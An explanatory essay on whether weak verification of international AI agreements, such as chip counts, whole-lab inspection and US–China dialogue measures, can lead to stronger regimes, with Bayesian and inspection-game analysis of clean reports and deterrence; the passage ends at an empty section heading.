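# Weak AI verification as a first step toward stronger regimes

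## What weak verification means and what is claimed for it

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party follows an agreed rule. In AI policy, the party is usually a state under a treaty, or a company under a law or a pledge, and the rule concerns how it develops or deploys AI models. States have checked each other's missiles and reactors for decades, but they have hardly started with AI, and most of the tools that might catch a rival determined to cheat are still prototypes or designs. Some researchers therefore propose starting with checks that everyone involved knows are limited, and strengthening them later. Critics think the limited checks could hinder stronger ones.

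Suppose that two states agree not to train AI models beyond a certain scale, and that each opens its declared (self-reported) data centres to the other's inspectors. The *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, lists what such inspectors could do almost immediately: count the chips, examine them for tampering, audit the site's security and set up cameras. If the treaty allows only these measures, the inspectors can observe the number and type of chips but not what they compute. They cannot see whether the chips only run finished models, as the host claims, and they never visit a building that the host left off its list.

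Compute is the chips and processing time used to train and run AI models. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers against large amounts of data, and inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. MIRI points out that most chips that can do inference can also do training, so counting chips doesn't show which of the two is happening. One way to find out is recomputation, in which the verifier reruns a sample of the declared work and checks whether the results match the declaration. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that both sides supply computers for this and cross-check the results. Reruns can differ slightly even when the declaration is true, because chips round numbers in different ways, but *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) traces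 these differences to rounding decisions that software can predict and reproduce.

In agreements between two states, each state then nearly always decides whether the evidence about the other is good enough. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Who Watches?*, a study of 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements, finds that the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. They also choose the standard they apply. An article in War on the Rocks recounts that the two sides in the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks proposed different numbers of inspections. Each number reflected how much remaining doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist.

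### Five ways for a check to fall short

Weak verification would miss many serious violations because its scope, access, tools or independence is limited. Strong verification is likely to detect a serious violation by a determined party early enough for others to respond. Most real arrangements fall between the two. Because a regime can do well on one dimension and fail badly on another, it is useful to assess five dimensions separately.

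Scope is what the check covers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that declared uses of compute follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared uses include secret work inside known data centres and work on unreported chips, whether in data centres or scattered elsewhere. Counting chips at declared sites does not address unreported chips, and helps with secret work at known sites only to the extent that it shows how much hardware the host must account for. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) calls the failure to design nuclear safeguards with secret facilities in mind perhaps the biggest failure in that field.

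Depth of access is how much inspectors can see, whether that is the building, the chips, the power meter, the activity logs, or the code and data. How much they need to see depends on the rule. Cankaya argues that aggregate figures, such as the total computation behind a model or the split between training and inference, would not be enough against covert development. They are also of little use for checking compliance with finer rules, such as a requirement that only approved models be used. He wants evidence that identifies every individual piece of work, but asks readers whether this standard is too demanding.

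Detection probability is the chance that a check reveals a violation that is taking place. Inspectors with excellent access to one site in fifty may still have a poor chance of detecting a violation. This probability also affects deterrence. In the model that Cankaya borrows from cryptography, a party that needs to stay hidden refrains from cheating when the likelihood of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. A modest chance of detection may therefore deter cheating only when the expected gain is small. Detection probability also determines how to interpret a report that no violation was detected, which is not proof that none took place.

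Verification also has to be timely. Baker and colleagues consider projects that occupy thousands of chips for several months. An annual audit of the logs could accurately detect such a project, but only after the developer had finished the model and copied it elsewhere. Ambiguous evidence also causes delays, because a mismatch in a recomputed sample may come from cheating, faulty evaluation software or a cosmic ray, and the parties must establish which before they act.

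Independence depends on who does the checking, who pays them and who chooses what they check. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the leading AI companies would fund and that would test the models they volunteer, up to thirty days before release. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* objects that this places measurement inside the institutions being measured. Self-reporting is the least independent arrangement, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* states plainly that it does not replace outside checks.

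Arms-control researchers have begun to score treaties along similar lines. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, rate 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables:

- the number of mechanisms
- the depth of access
- the independence of the inspectors
- whether inspections start automatically
- provisions for satellites and other national means of observation
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

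START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear arms, scores highest, at 58.69. These variables overlap well with scope, access and independence, and automatic inspections bear on timeliness, but none of them covers detection probability. The score describes what a treaty permits, using weights that the researchers chose and that users of their tool can change, so it is not an estimate of how often cheating would be caught.

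### Why low-tech does not mean weak

Low-tech verification relies on people, records and physical access. The terms "weak" and "strong" describe the access a verifier has, not whether the method is low-tech or cryptographic.

Inspectors under START I, its successor New START and the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles mostly counted things and measured their length. Baker finds no known major failure in these verification systems. However, the inspectors visited declared sites and left the search for secret ones to satellites and other intelligence, and the systems were little tested because there were so few known attempts at serious cheating. For AI, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that many of the ideal tools are not yet feasible, but argue that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can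 often substitute for them.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes close to the most extensive version of this idea. Under "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and compute records. Chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data would help to expose hidden projects. This low-tech design is potentially strong and requires no new inventions, but each government would have to let its main rival read its companies' confidential records. The essay's answer is that states can steal most of those secrets anyway, which will not persuade every security service.

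Sophisticated tools can also be weak. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a technical method for producing raw evidence of how a cluster of chips has been used, but the method does not cover undeclared compute. Confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result, is already on the market. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a serious attempt by the United States or China to break it.

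Baker and colleagues recommend six layers of verification. Three depend on devices in or around the chips, and Baker and colleagues expect that determined parties could get around these until research advances substantially. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These could give some assurance with little preparation, but nobody knows how much, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

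The chip count in the opening case is weak verification because the treaty lets inspectors examine only the hardware. If it also let them read the logs, they would be doing a different kind of check.

### Research, trials and binding regimes

Calls to "start now" on AI verification run together activities that carry quite different commitments.

Research on tools, in which engineers build devices, attack them and publish the results, commits nobody to anything. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of this sort, initiated by the Future of Life Institute. About 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and non-profit organisations drew up plans there for verifying future treaties.

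In a joint trial, the parties run a check together but owe each other nothing afterwards. In Harack's example, OpenMined (a non-profit), the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed that they could inspect a piece of code together and run it on private data from more than one of them without revealing that data to each other. Technical exchanges between governments can also be free of obligation. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit the two countries' talks to a modest sharing of good practice, with no arms-control-style deal.

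A binding regime with weak checks requires much more of its parties. They accept a rule and a duty to submit to inspection, knowing that the inspectors would miss a lot.

Weak binding regimes, research programmes and trials can all build capacity. A research programme trains specialists, a trial can reveal that a sensor does not work, and either may bring in money. Baker and colleagues list research funding, pilot programmes and red teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a system in order to find its flaws) among the field's needs, none of which requires a treaty. Since trained staff and better sensors can be produced without a weak binding regime, its advocates have to show what else it would add.

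Authority is the best candidate for what a weak regime adds to workshops and trials, since a workshop cannot give inspectors a right of entry. Baker recommends "an initial, incomplete verification system" whose powers and precedents would let states close the gaps quickly once they have the political will. A binding rule may also expose problems that a cooperative trial hides, because partners in a trial want it to succeed, while a party bound by a rule may gain from defeating the check. This benefit is easy to overstate, because inspectors learn nothing from violations that nobody detects. A regime also has to deal with accusations. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure of escalating disclosure that ends in a verdict of technical error or malice. They could rehearse this procedure in a trial, but they would learn whether it works only when a government has something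 to lose from the verdict.

Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. If that is right, the alternative to a weak regime is five years of research and trials with no regime. But the estimate may be wrong, since expert estimates for verification built into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The Board favours an incremental approach that begins with self-reporting or cryptographically protected records.

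### The first-step argument and the objection to it

The first-step argument rests on three causal claims about a weak regime: it builds institutions and skilled staff, it exposes weak tools through use, and it attracts funding that would not otherwise have arrived. The objection is that a weak regime may create false assurance, which is more confidence in compliance than the check's detection probability justifies. It may also produce lock-in, where a weak standard persists because rules, interests or sunk costs make it hard to replace, and it may divert people and money from better measures. All six are causal claims that evidence can bear on, and all can be true at once.

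| Claimed effect of a weak regime | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Builds institutions and skilled staff | Its inspectors, powers and procedures carry over into a stronger regime, which arrives sooner than where there was only research | Staff master routines that a stronger regime has no use for |
| Exposes weak tools | Operators find and repair faults that laboratory tests and trials had missed | Faults stay hidden, or the parties keep them secret |
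| Attracts funding | Research budgets rise after the regime starts and before any scandal | Budgets stay flat, or rise only after a public failure |
| Creates false assurance | Officials treat clean reports as proof and cut back other sources | Officials describe the gaps accurately and keep watching by other means |
| Produces lock-in | Known gaps stay open for years while parties defend the existing rules | Parties widen scope or access soon after they learn of a gap |
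| Diverts effort | Specialists leave work on stronger tools to run the weak checks | The total supply of people and money grows |

The most important evidence for weak verification as a first step is Baker's observation that all the strongest nuclear verification systems succeeded weaker ones. This alone does not show whether weak systems tend to lead to stronger ones, because that also depends on how many weak systems stayed weak.

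It is similarly hard to tell what causes funding and reform. In Baker's account, governments strengthened nuclear inspections in the 1990s because they discovered that Iraq had nearly built a bomb despite them. The reform could be credited to that shock or to the weak regime, which had already provided an inspectorate to strengthen. Designers of an AI regime would draw very different lessons from these two explanations, and waiting for an equivalent shock in AI could be harmful.

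Baker assumes that experts scrutinise high-stakes verification systems so closely that states will probably recognise a weak one when they rely on it. If so, false assurance is a smaller danger than critics fear, but states that know a check is weak still have less reason to trust each other and more reason to cheat first. The history he recounts gives reason to doubt the assumption. Some of the negotiators who left secret facilities out of the early nuclear safeguards apparently expected national intelligence agencies to find and report them, and in Iraq's case that did not happen.

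Lock-in should depend heavily on how a regime's rules can be changed. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors could adopt some new techniques after a majority vote, but a wider scope of inspection had to be ratified state by state, which took years longer, and it still does not apply everywhere. Both changes happened under the same agency, which suggests that lock-in depends partly on how the rules are written.

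Diversion is the hardest of the six to observe, because it requires an estimate of what the same people would otherwise have done. It is a concern because the field is so small. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes technical demonstrations and the research community as still in their infancy, short of talent, funding and coordination, and adds that one person with the right skills can make a difference. If so, an engineer who spends two years certifying chip counts is a loss to the design of network monitors, unless she joined the field because of the regime.

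## Proposals for where AI verification should begin

By the start of December 2026, the United States and China had begun talks about AI, and their presidents had reached an understanding about its military use. But neither government had publicly agreed to let the other check anything. People proposing a first step in AI verification therefore have almost no agreement to build on, and they disagree about how much to ask for. Some want foreign inspectors inside AI companies, while others would settle for shared research or better-informed conversations. Nobody has tried these proposals between rival states, so the evidence for them is expert judgement. How much weight a proposal deserves depends partly on whether an author interviewed people, estimated the odds of an outcome or only argued the case.

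### What the two governments have agreed

The current talks go back to the presidents' Beijing summit in May 2026. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a dialogue between the governments.

On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies also published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter signed by over 1,300 people. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, observes that the request is general enough to cover many different policies. The letter leaves open who would inspect whom.

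*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported on 21 September that the two countries had discussed AI during trade consultations. A few days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("superintelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI). It would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes a line for reporting AI incidents, which was also part of the announcement. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes a November speech in which Bessent said he expected the two countries to share practices for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. It is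 unclear whether the meeting due by November took place.

An incident line between rivals carries only the information that the affected government decides to send. It is therefore a form of self-reporting, and there is not yet a rule for governments to report on.

The Shenzhen understanding is closer to a rule. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as also saying that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. China's foreign ministry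 spoke only of keeping AI under human control and mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

The first limit on AI to come out of the current talks is in one of the hardest areas to verify, and a verifier could do little with it as it stands. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at once. An inspector would need different evidence in each case, and in both cases that evidence would be inside military command systems. Harack and colleagues had already written that verifying detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas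 such as weapons faces severe political obstacles.

The Shenzhen pledge might still be worth having if each side would keep to it anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander see a 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi as that kind of commitment. Each president had his own country's reasons for affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. But the Shenzhen pledge covers far more than nuclear weapons, and the temptation to break it is greater. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI precisely to decide and act faster than an adversary.

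The latest news concerns military contacts more than AI. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported in early December that Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year. The two countries' defence officials had met twice in November, on crisis communications and on unsafe encounters between their forces, and were slowly working towards a memorandum on preventing accidents.

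### Whole-lab inspection

The most demanding low-tech proposal is whole-lab inspection, which Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety describe in an AI Frontiers essay. They are responding to people who think a slowdown must wait for monitoring hardware that a hostile state cannot fool.

Under Choussat and Khoja's scheme, a government could respond to some political shock by putting inspectors into its own leading AI companies and slowing them down. It would then offer its rival a reciprocal audit, and inspectors from each country would move into the other's companies and data centres. They could read all digital records but not change them. Choussat and Khoja think this access would be easy to arrange, because AI companies constantly save logs of their experiments and most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Since no team of inspectors could read all of these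 records, they might direct the company's own AI agents, or outside AI systems they trust, to search them and flag possible violations for a person to review.

This access would let inspectors check rules that cannot be verified by counting chips. To enforce a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, inspectors would start with the jobs using the most compute and ask whether each was meant to make models more capable. They could also limit how long AI agents work unattended, track how much compute a company spends running models for its own use, and stop those models from launching training runs. Other rules could cover post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model at particular kinds of task. Inspectors would measure how much the model had improved and examine which skills its training data targeted.

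Inspectors would look for projects in buildings they never enter by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips at the declared sites. Any large shortfall at those sites would need explaining.

Choussat and Khoja believe that joint inspection of this kind could support "many years of delay", in which the two countries would develop more sophisticated verification. As in the first-step argument, simple checks come first and better tools later. But Choussat and Khoja expect the early checks to be strong enough to catch violations reliably from the beginning, and the extra years are for improving a regime that already works.

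The technical case is good but somewhat overstated. The inspectors would depend heavily on logs produced by the inspected company, which are no more reliable than its declarations until someone tests them against the hardware. A state that wanted to cheat could label forbidden work as permitted. Having inspectors on the premises would make cheating riskier, since many employees would have to keep quiet, but the essay gives little detail on how inspectors would catch a false log. An AI agent supplied by the company it is auditing raises the same problem.

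The essay also compares the scheme with the inspections in which Russia and the United States counted warheads at each other's bases. Hostile inspectors can usually agree on a number of warheads, but whether an experiment counts as capabilities research is a matter of opinion, and inspectors from competing governments will often disagree.

The political demands are much greater. Each government would have to open to its rival the companies on which it is staking its technological future, some of which may also do military work. According to VOA, Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Choussat and Khoja reply that shared danger could change attitudes quickly, and that if a country refused or withdrew access, its rival could still slow it down through export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on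 training runs. A government using these means of coercion would learn less about its rival's activities than it would from inspections. The essay reports no interviews or trials. It shows that willing governments could take steps immediately, but doesn't estimate how likely governments are to become willing.

### Plan A and the case for smaller obligations

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes an even larger bargain. In its "Plan A" scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The group is recommending this plan, not predicting it.

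Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise the plan in their introduction to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what was going on, and companies would publish nearly everything about how they train their models. About 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. The authors think a hidden project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody could resume the race with far more compute than before.

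Unlike whole-lab inspection, Plan A relies on hardware that engineers have yet to finish, and it makes most research secrets public instead of showing them to a few inspectors. Outside researchers could then notice what an inspector had missed, but publication would also reveal the leading country's methods to everyone else.

Rodriguez and Cox give Plan A, "or something like it", a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports individual estimates of 3 to 15%, perhaps for a narrower version, and a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 6% a year. Combining Friedman's figures gives a chance of about 2 to 8% that Plan A happens and gets through its first decade without collapse or serious impairment. Kokotajlo puts the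 chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even with Plan A, which he still considers better than the alternatives. All these figures concern the politics of the deal or the danger of the technology, so they are little help in judging whether inspectors would catch a violator.

Friedman, who writes a newsletter, thinks Plan A treats a common danger as if it were a bargain that both sides would accept. The plan would be hard to accept in Washington because it gives Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up. If a deal preserved a decisive American lead instead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better verification doesn't help with this, because it can only show whether a party is keeping to terms it has already accepted. Friedman also rejects the idea that monitoring removes the need for trust. The parties would still have to trust the initial declarations of compute, the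 monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes, and each would have to believe that the other's inspectors were not mainly there to spy.

He also doubts that either state could do what the plan requires. The Chinese government can direct companies and build quickly, but independent auditing and truthful disclosure of military-linked work go against the way it governs. The United States has stronger legal institutions and private technical expertise, but private companies own the laboratories and data centres, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. These objections apply almost as much to whole-lab inspection. He objects, too, that the scenario reaches worldwide enforcement in about three years even though, by his account, the project concedes in its own assessment that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring is behind schedule or not started.

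Friedman would begin with obligations that are cheap to accept and easy to leave:

- notifying each other of agreed activities
- managed access to declared civilian clusters of chips
- common tests for a few catastrophic capabilities
- crisis hotlines
- human control over the use of nuclear weapons
- some relief from export controls in return for compliance

He would supplement these with limited inspections, outside arbitration, withdrawal periods and domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. Further measures could follow, possibly leading to Plan A in the distant future.

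Friedman argues for a weak binding regime. Inspectors who see only declared civilian clusters would miss military projects and anything undeclared, and Friedman doesn't claim otherwise. Reversible concessions have an advantage because a state that discovers cheating can take back what it gave. But a party can also withdraw when inspections begin to reveal something embarrassing. The case for a weak regime as a first step depends on governments moving from narrow duties to wider ones, and the essay doesn't explain what would push them to do so. Friedman reasons from the interests of the two states and gives no odds of his own.

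He disagrees with Kokotajlo less about the next few years than about the long-term goal. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Rodriguez and Cox list smaller measures that he would pursue in the meantime, including chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers and a requirement that companies use, for example, 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and development. To check compliance with that last rule, a verifier would have to tell one use from the other inside a working data centre. Checking a foreign rival would require either trustworthy records or some of the hardware that Plan A still lacks.

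### Talks and preparation without a regime

Several authors would postpone binding obligations. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want the US and China to use their dialogue to discuss technical problems that both recognise, such as models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to compare ways of testing for them. They reject a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, to seek agreements that would constrain AI development in both countries. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the talks define red lines, but MacCarthy and Schonander think this is premature until repeated contact has restored a minimum of trust.

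Their caution draws on one failure, a May 2024 meeting in Geneva to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade. An inspection regime would have the same problem if the delegates could not judge each other's evidence, so practice at sending delegations with matching expertise would be useful whatever comes later.

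Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce risks for its own reasons while keeping the other informed. A binding agreement would be a bonus. He argues that American officials don't have to take their counterparts at their word, because in a long conversation they can usually tell whether the other side has thought hard about a risk, and this helps them predict what it will do. That is plausible, but a delegation that understands a risk well may still represent a government that has decided to take it. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough if the technology moves quickly.

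IFP wants governments to develop verification technology as well as hold talks. Its response to the July letter makes 23 recommendations, which it chose partly because they would be useful even if automated AI research turned out to be harmless. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a budget of at least $84 million a year, would lead a consortium with industry to develop verification tools. The consortium would set up hardware for testing them, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Intelligence agencies would develop their own ways of monitoring foreign compute. This is the only one of these measures that could produce evidence about China without its consent.

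All this would prepare for a conditional policy, in which analysts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were dangerous and set a threshold. If companies crossed it, the government would encourage them to move compute and staff into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. IFP also wants the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures, so that an agreement would be possible if needed. But it also recommends tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend the American lead. If Friedman is right about how Beijing would see an agreement that locks in that lead, these controls could make the verification measures harder to use.

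China would have good reason to suspect a monitoring device that only Americans had designed, and the United States would have equal reason to suspect one that only China had designed. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of twelve that includes American and Chinese researchers, discusses how the two countries could carry out research that both of them trust. The paper, published on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, also examines how to turn a broad goal into a concrete claim that someone can check. The Shenzhen understanding still lacks such a claim. The paper covers three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, but doesn't propose a regime to start now. The group considers some of the mechanisms more mature than others and says that practical arrangements will need more research and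 testing, and the involvement of officials and industry.

Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, expects verification tools to arrive gradually, in steps. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the first step, but pilots of its devices and others can test the prediction. Harack and colleagues argue more generally for investing early, because research and changes in state policy can make a future agreement less burdensome and ease the security worries that would otherwise block it.

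### What the judgements rest on

Baker, Kulp and colleagues drew on interviews with 18 experts, existing literature and their own analysis to study international verification. They concluded that states could eventually verify rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips by combining six largely independent layers of verification, so that one failure would not bring down the whole system. The interviews therefore support a technical design and a list of unsolved problems, but the researchers did not poll the experts on where to begin or measure whether a limited regime would bring the full system closer.

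Scher and Thiergart are more specific about what states could do in the meantime. They compare two ways to establish where AI chips are: physical inspections and an on-chip mechanism that would report the chip's location remotely. Inspections could start immediately if the host opens its data centres, so a state that cannot trust the mechanism can send inspectors instead. This works well for verifying location, because an inspector can see a chip and read its serial number. Verifying how chips are used is more intrusive, because the inspector will soon ask for the logs and the code. A government that agrees to every such request ends up allowing inspection of the whole lab.

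| Author | First step | What should follow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers | Foreign inspectors with read-only access to entire companies | Years of delay, with better tools | Argument and historical analogy |
| AI Futures Project | A US–China deal covering nearly all compute | A decade of slower, open development | Detailed scenario with stated odds |
| Friedman | Narrow duties and limited inspections | More layers, if politics allows | Argument from state interests |
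| MacCarthy and Schonander | Exchange of testing methods | Possibly red lines, once trust has grown | Argument and one failed meeting |
| Sheehan | Safety work in parallel | Binding agreements as a bonus | Argument |
| IFP | Test sites, prizes and a verifiable data centre | The option of pacing research past a threshold | Policy analysis |
| Shih and colleagues | Research that both countries trust | Arrangements that both can accept | Lessons from past cooperation |

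Of these authors, only Friedman argues for a weak binding regime, though Baker earlier made a similar call for an incomplete system with powers to grow. The UN Scientific Advisory Board comes close to this position by favouring self-reporting as a starting point. Choussat and Khoja, like the AI Futures Project, want strong verification from the outset. The others argue for preparation, and their arguments are consistent with opposing a weak treaty.

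Much of the disagreement is about whether verification lacks political will or adequate tools. Choussat and Khoja think the shortage is of political will, which they say could appear rapidly. If they are right, a small regime already running would have an advantage over a research programme, because its inspectors would know the sites and have a legal right to enter them. If the shortage is instead of tools that can withstand a hostile state, as Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems suggests, engineers may do more good in a test laboratory than working on a small regime.

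## What a clean report from a weak check is worth

If two governments adopted a small regime like the one Friedman proposes, its inspectors would mostly file clean reports, stating that they had detected no violation. Each government would then have to decide how much a clean report should reassure it. It could calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, if it could estimate numerically how likely the other government was to be cheating before the report and how reliable the inspectors are.

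Let v be the chance, before the inspection, that the rival is violating the agreement. Let p be the detection probability, and f the chance of a false alarm, in which inspectors report a violation by a party that is complying. After a clean report, the chance of a violation is:

v(1 − p) / [v(1 − p) + (1 − v)(1 − f)]

The part before the slash is the chance that the rival is cheating and the inspectors miss it. The part in square brackets is that chance plus the chance that the rival is complying and the inspectors find nothing.

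The numbers in the following examples are illustrative and do not describe any real AI regime. Suppose that v is 20% and there are no false alarms. Out of 100 states, 20 would be cheating. Inspectors with a 30% chance of detecting a cheat would catch six of them and give clean reports to the other 14 and to the 80 that comply. So 14 of the 94 clean reports would be wrong, and a clean report would lower the chance of a violation only from 20% to 14.9%. It provides little information because the weak check produces a clean report 94% of the time. With 90% detection, the inspectors would miss only two cheats, and the chance of a violation after a clean report would fall to 2.4%.

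False alarms reduce the reliability of accusations more than that of clean reports. If the weak check also produced accusations against 5% of compliant states, a clean report would leave a 15.6% chance of a violation, but an accusation would be correct only 60% of the time.

A weak check also does little to settle arguments between people who started with different suspicions. If a check has a 30% chance of detecting cheating, a clean report lowers a hawk's estimate that the other side is cheating from 50% to 41%, and a dove's from 5% to 3.6%. With a 90% chance of detection, their estimates would fall to 9% and 0.5%. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that states, like individuals, tend to use evidence to reinforce their existing attitudes. Weak evidence makes this easy because it changes neither side's estimate much.

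### Why five clean reports may be worth no more than one

Repeating the inspection helps if each one has an independent 30% chance of catching the violation. Five inspections would then all miss it only 16.8% of the time, and five clean reports would reduce the chance of a violation from 20% to about 4.0%.

That calculation assumes the misses are independent. Suppose instead that every inspection counts chips at declared sites, and that 70% of possible violations would be in buildings the host left off its list. The first inspection would find any violation at the declared sites, and the next four would cover the same sites again. After five clean reports, the chance of a violation is still 14.9%.

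Most real regimes would fall in between. Suppose inspectors cannot detect 40% of violations, and each inspection has a 50% chance of catching any of the rest. A single inspection again detects 30% of violations overall. After five clean reports, the chance of a violation is 9.5%, and no number of clean reports could bring it below 9.1%.

Repeated inspections can therefore produce false assurance. After five clean reports, an official who assumes the inspections are independent will believe the risk is 4.0% when it may be 14.9%. She cannot detect the error from the reports, because five clean reports look the same in either case. Her confidence grows with every inspection, although the evidence stopped improving after the first one.

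A better remedy is to use methods that fail for different reasons. Harack and colleagues regard all verification tools as imperfect and recommend combinations that address each tool's weaknesses. Interviews with staff might reveal a building that no chip count would find. But methods that look different can still miss the same thing, for instance if the inspectors choose both the sites and the interviewees from the host's list.

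False assurance can also come from checking the wrong claim precisely. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, examine cryptographic and statistical methods for verifying what AI companies say about their systems. They argue that these methods rely on unexamined assumptions to turn complicated governance problems into computations, and that these assumptions leave loopholes for dishonest developers and lead to misplaced trust. For example, a method might prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company ran a particular safety test, while the rule people care about is that the model should be safe. Even if the proof is mathematically perfect, the probability of detecting breaches of that rule could be low.

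### When a modest chance of detection deters

A check that gives governments little information may still deter cheating. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes an inspector who wants above all to deter illegal activity and, failing that, to detect it as soon and with as high a probability as possible.

Let G be what a state gains from cheating undetected, and L what it loses if inspectors catch it. A state that cheats gets G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so it can expect (1 − p)G − pL. If complying brings neither gain nor loss, cheating is unattractive when pL is greater than (1 − p)G. Adding pG to both sides gives p(G + L) > G, and therefore:

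p > G / (G + L)

With a 30% chance of detection, the loss has to be more than two and a third times the gain. The table sets the gain (G) at 10 units and varies the loss.

| Loss if caught (L) | Detection needed to deter | Expected result of cheating at 30% detection | Expected result at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| 10 | 50% | +4 | −8 |
| 30 | 25% | −2 | −26 |
| 90 | 10% | −20 | −80 |

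A check with a 30% chance of detecting a violation thus deters a state that would lose 30 units if caught, but not one that would lose 10. If the gain from cheating rises to 100 units because the state expects a lasting lead in AI, a loss of 30 deters it only when the chance of detection exceeds 77%. A weak check can protect a rule that states are strongly tempted to break only if the other parties can impose a heavy penalty.

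Inspectors do not control the penalty. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), replying to comments on its nuclear abolition work, argued that even perfect verification would not solve the problem of deterring or defeating a state that chose to break the rules. If other governments are unlikely to act on a finding, L is small, and better sensors will not make up for that.

The p in the formula is also the cheat's own estimate of its chance of being caught at the particular violation it has in mind. An average detection rate of 30% will not deter a state that knows about an unlisted building, because its chance of getting caught there may be close to zero. Unpredictable inspections help with violations that inspectors can reach. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses contests in which an inspector has a limited number of visits. It finds that an inspector who can commit in advance to a suitable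 random plan will induce legal behaviour for as long as inspections remain, but the deterrent ends with the last visit.

### Detection that comes too late

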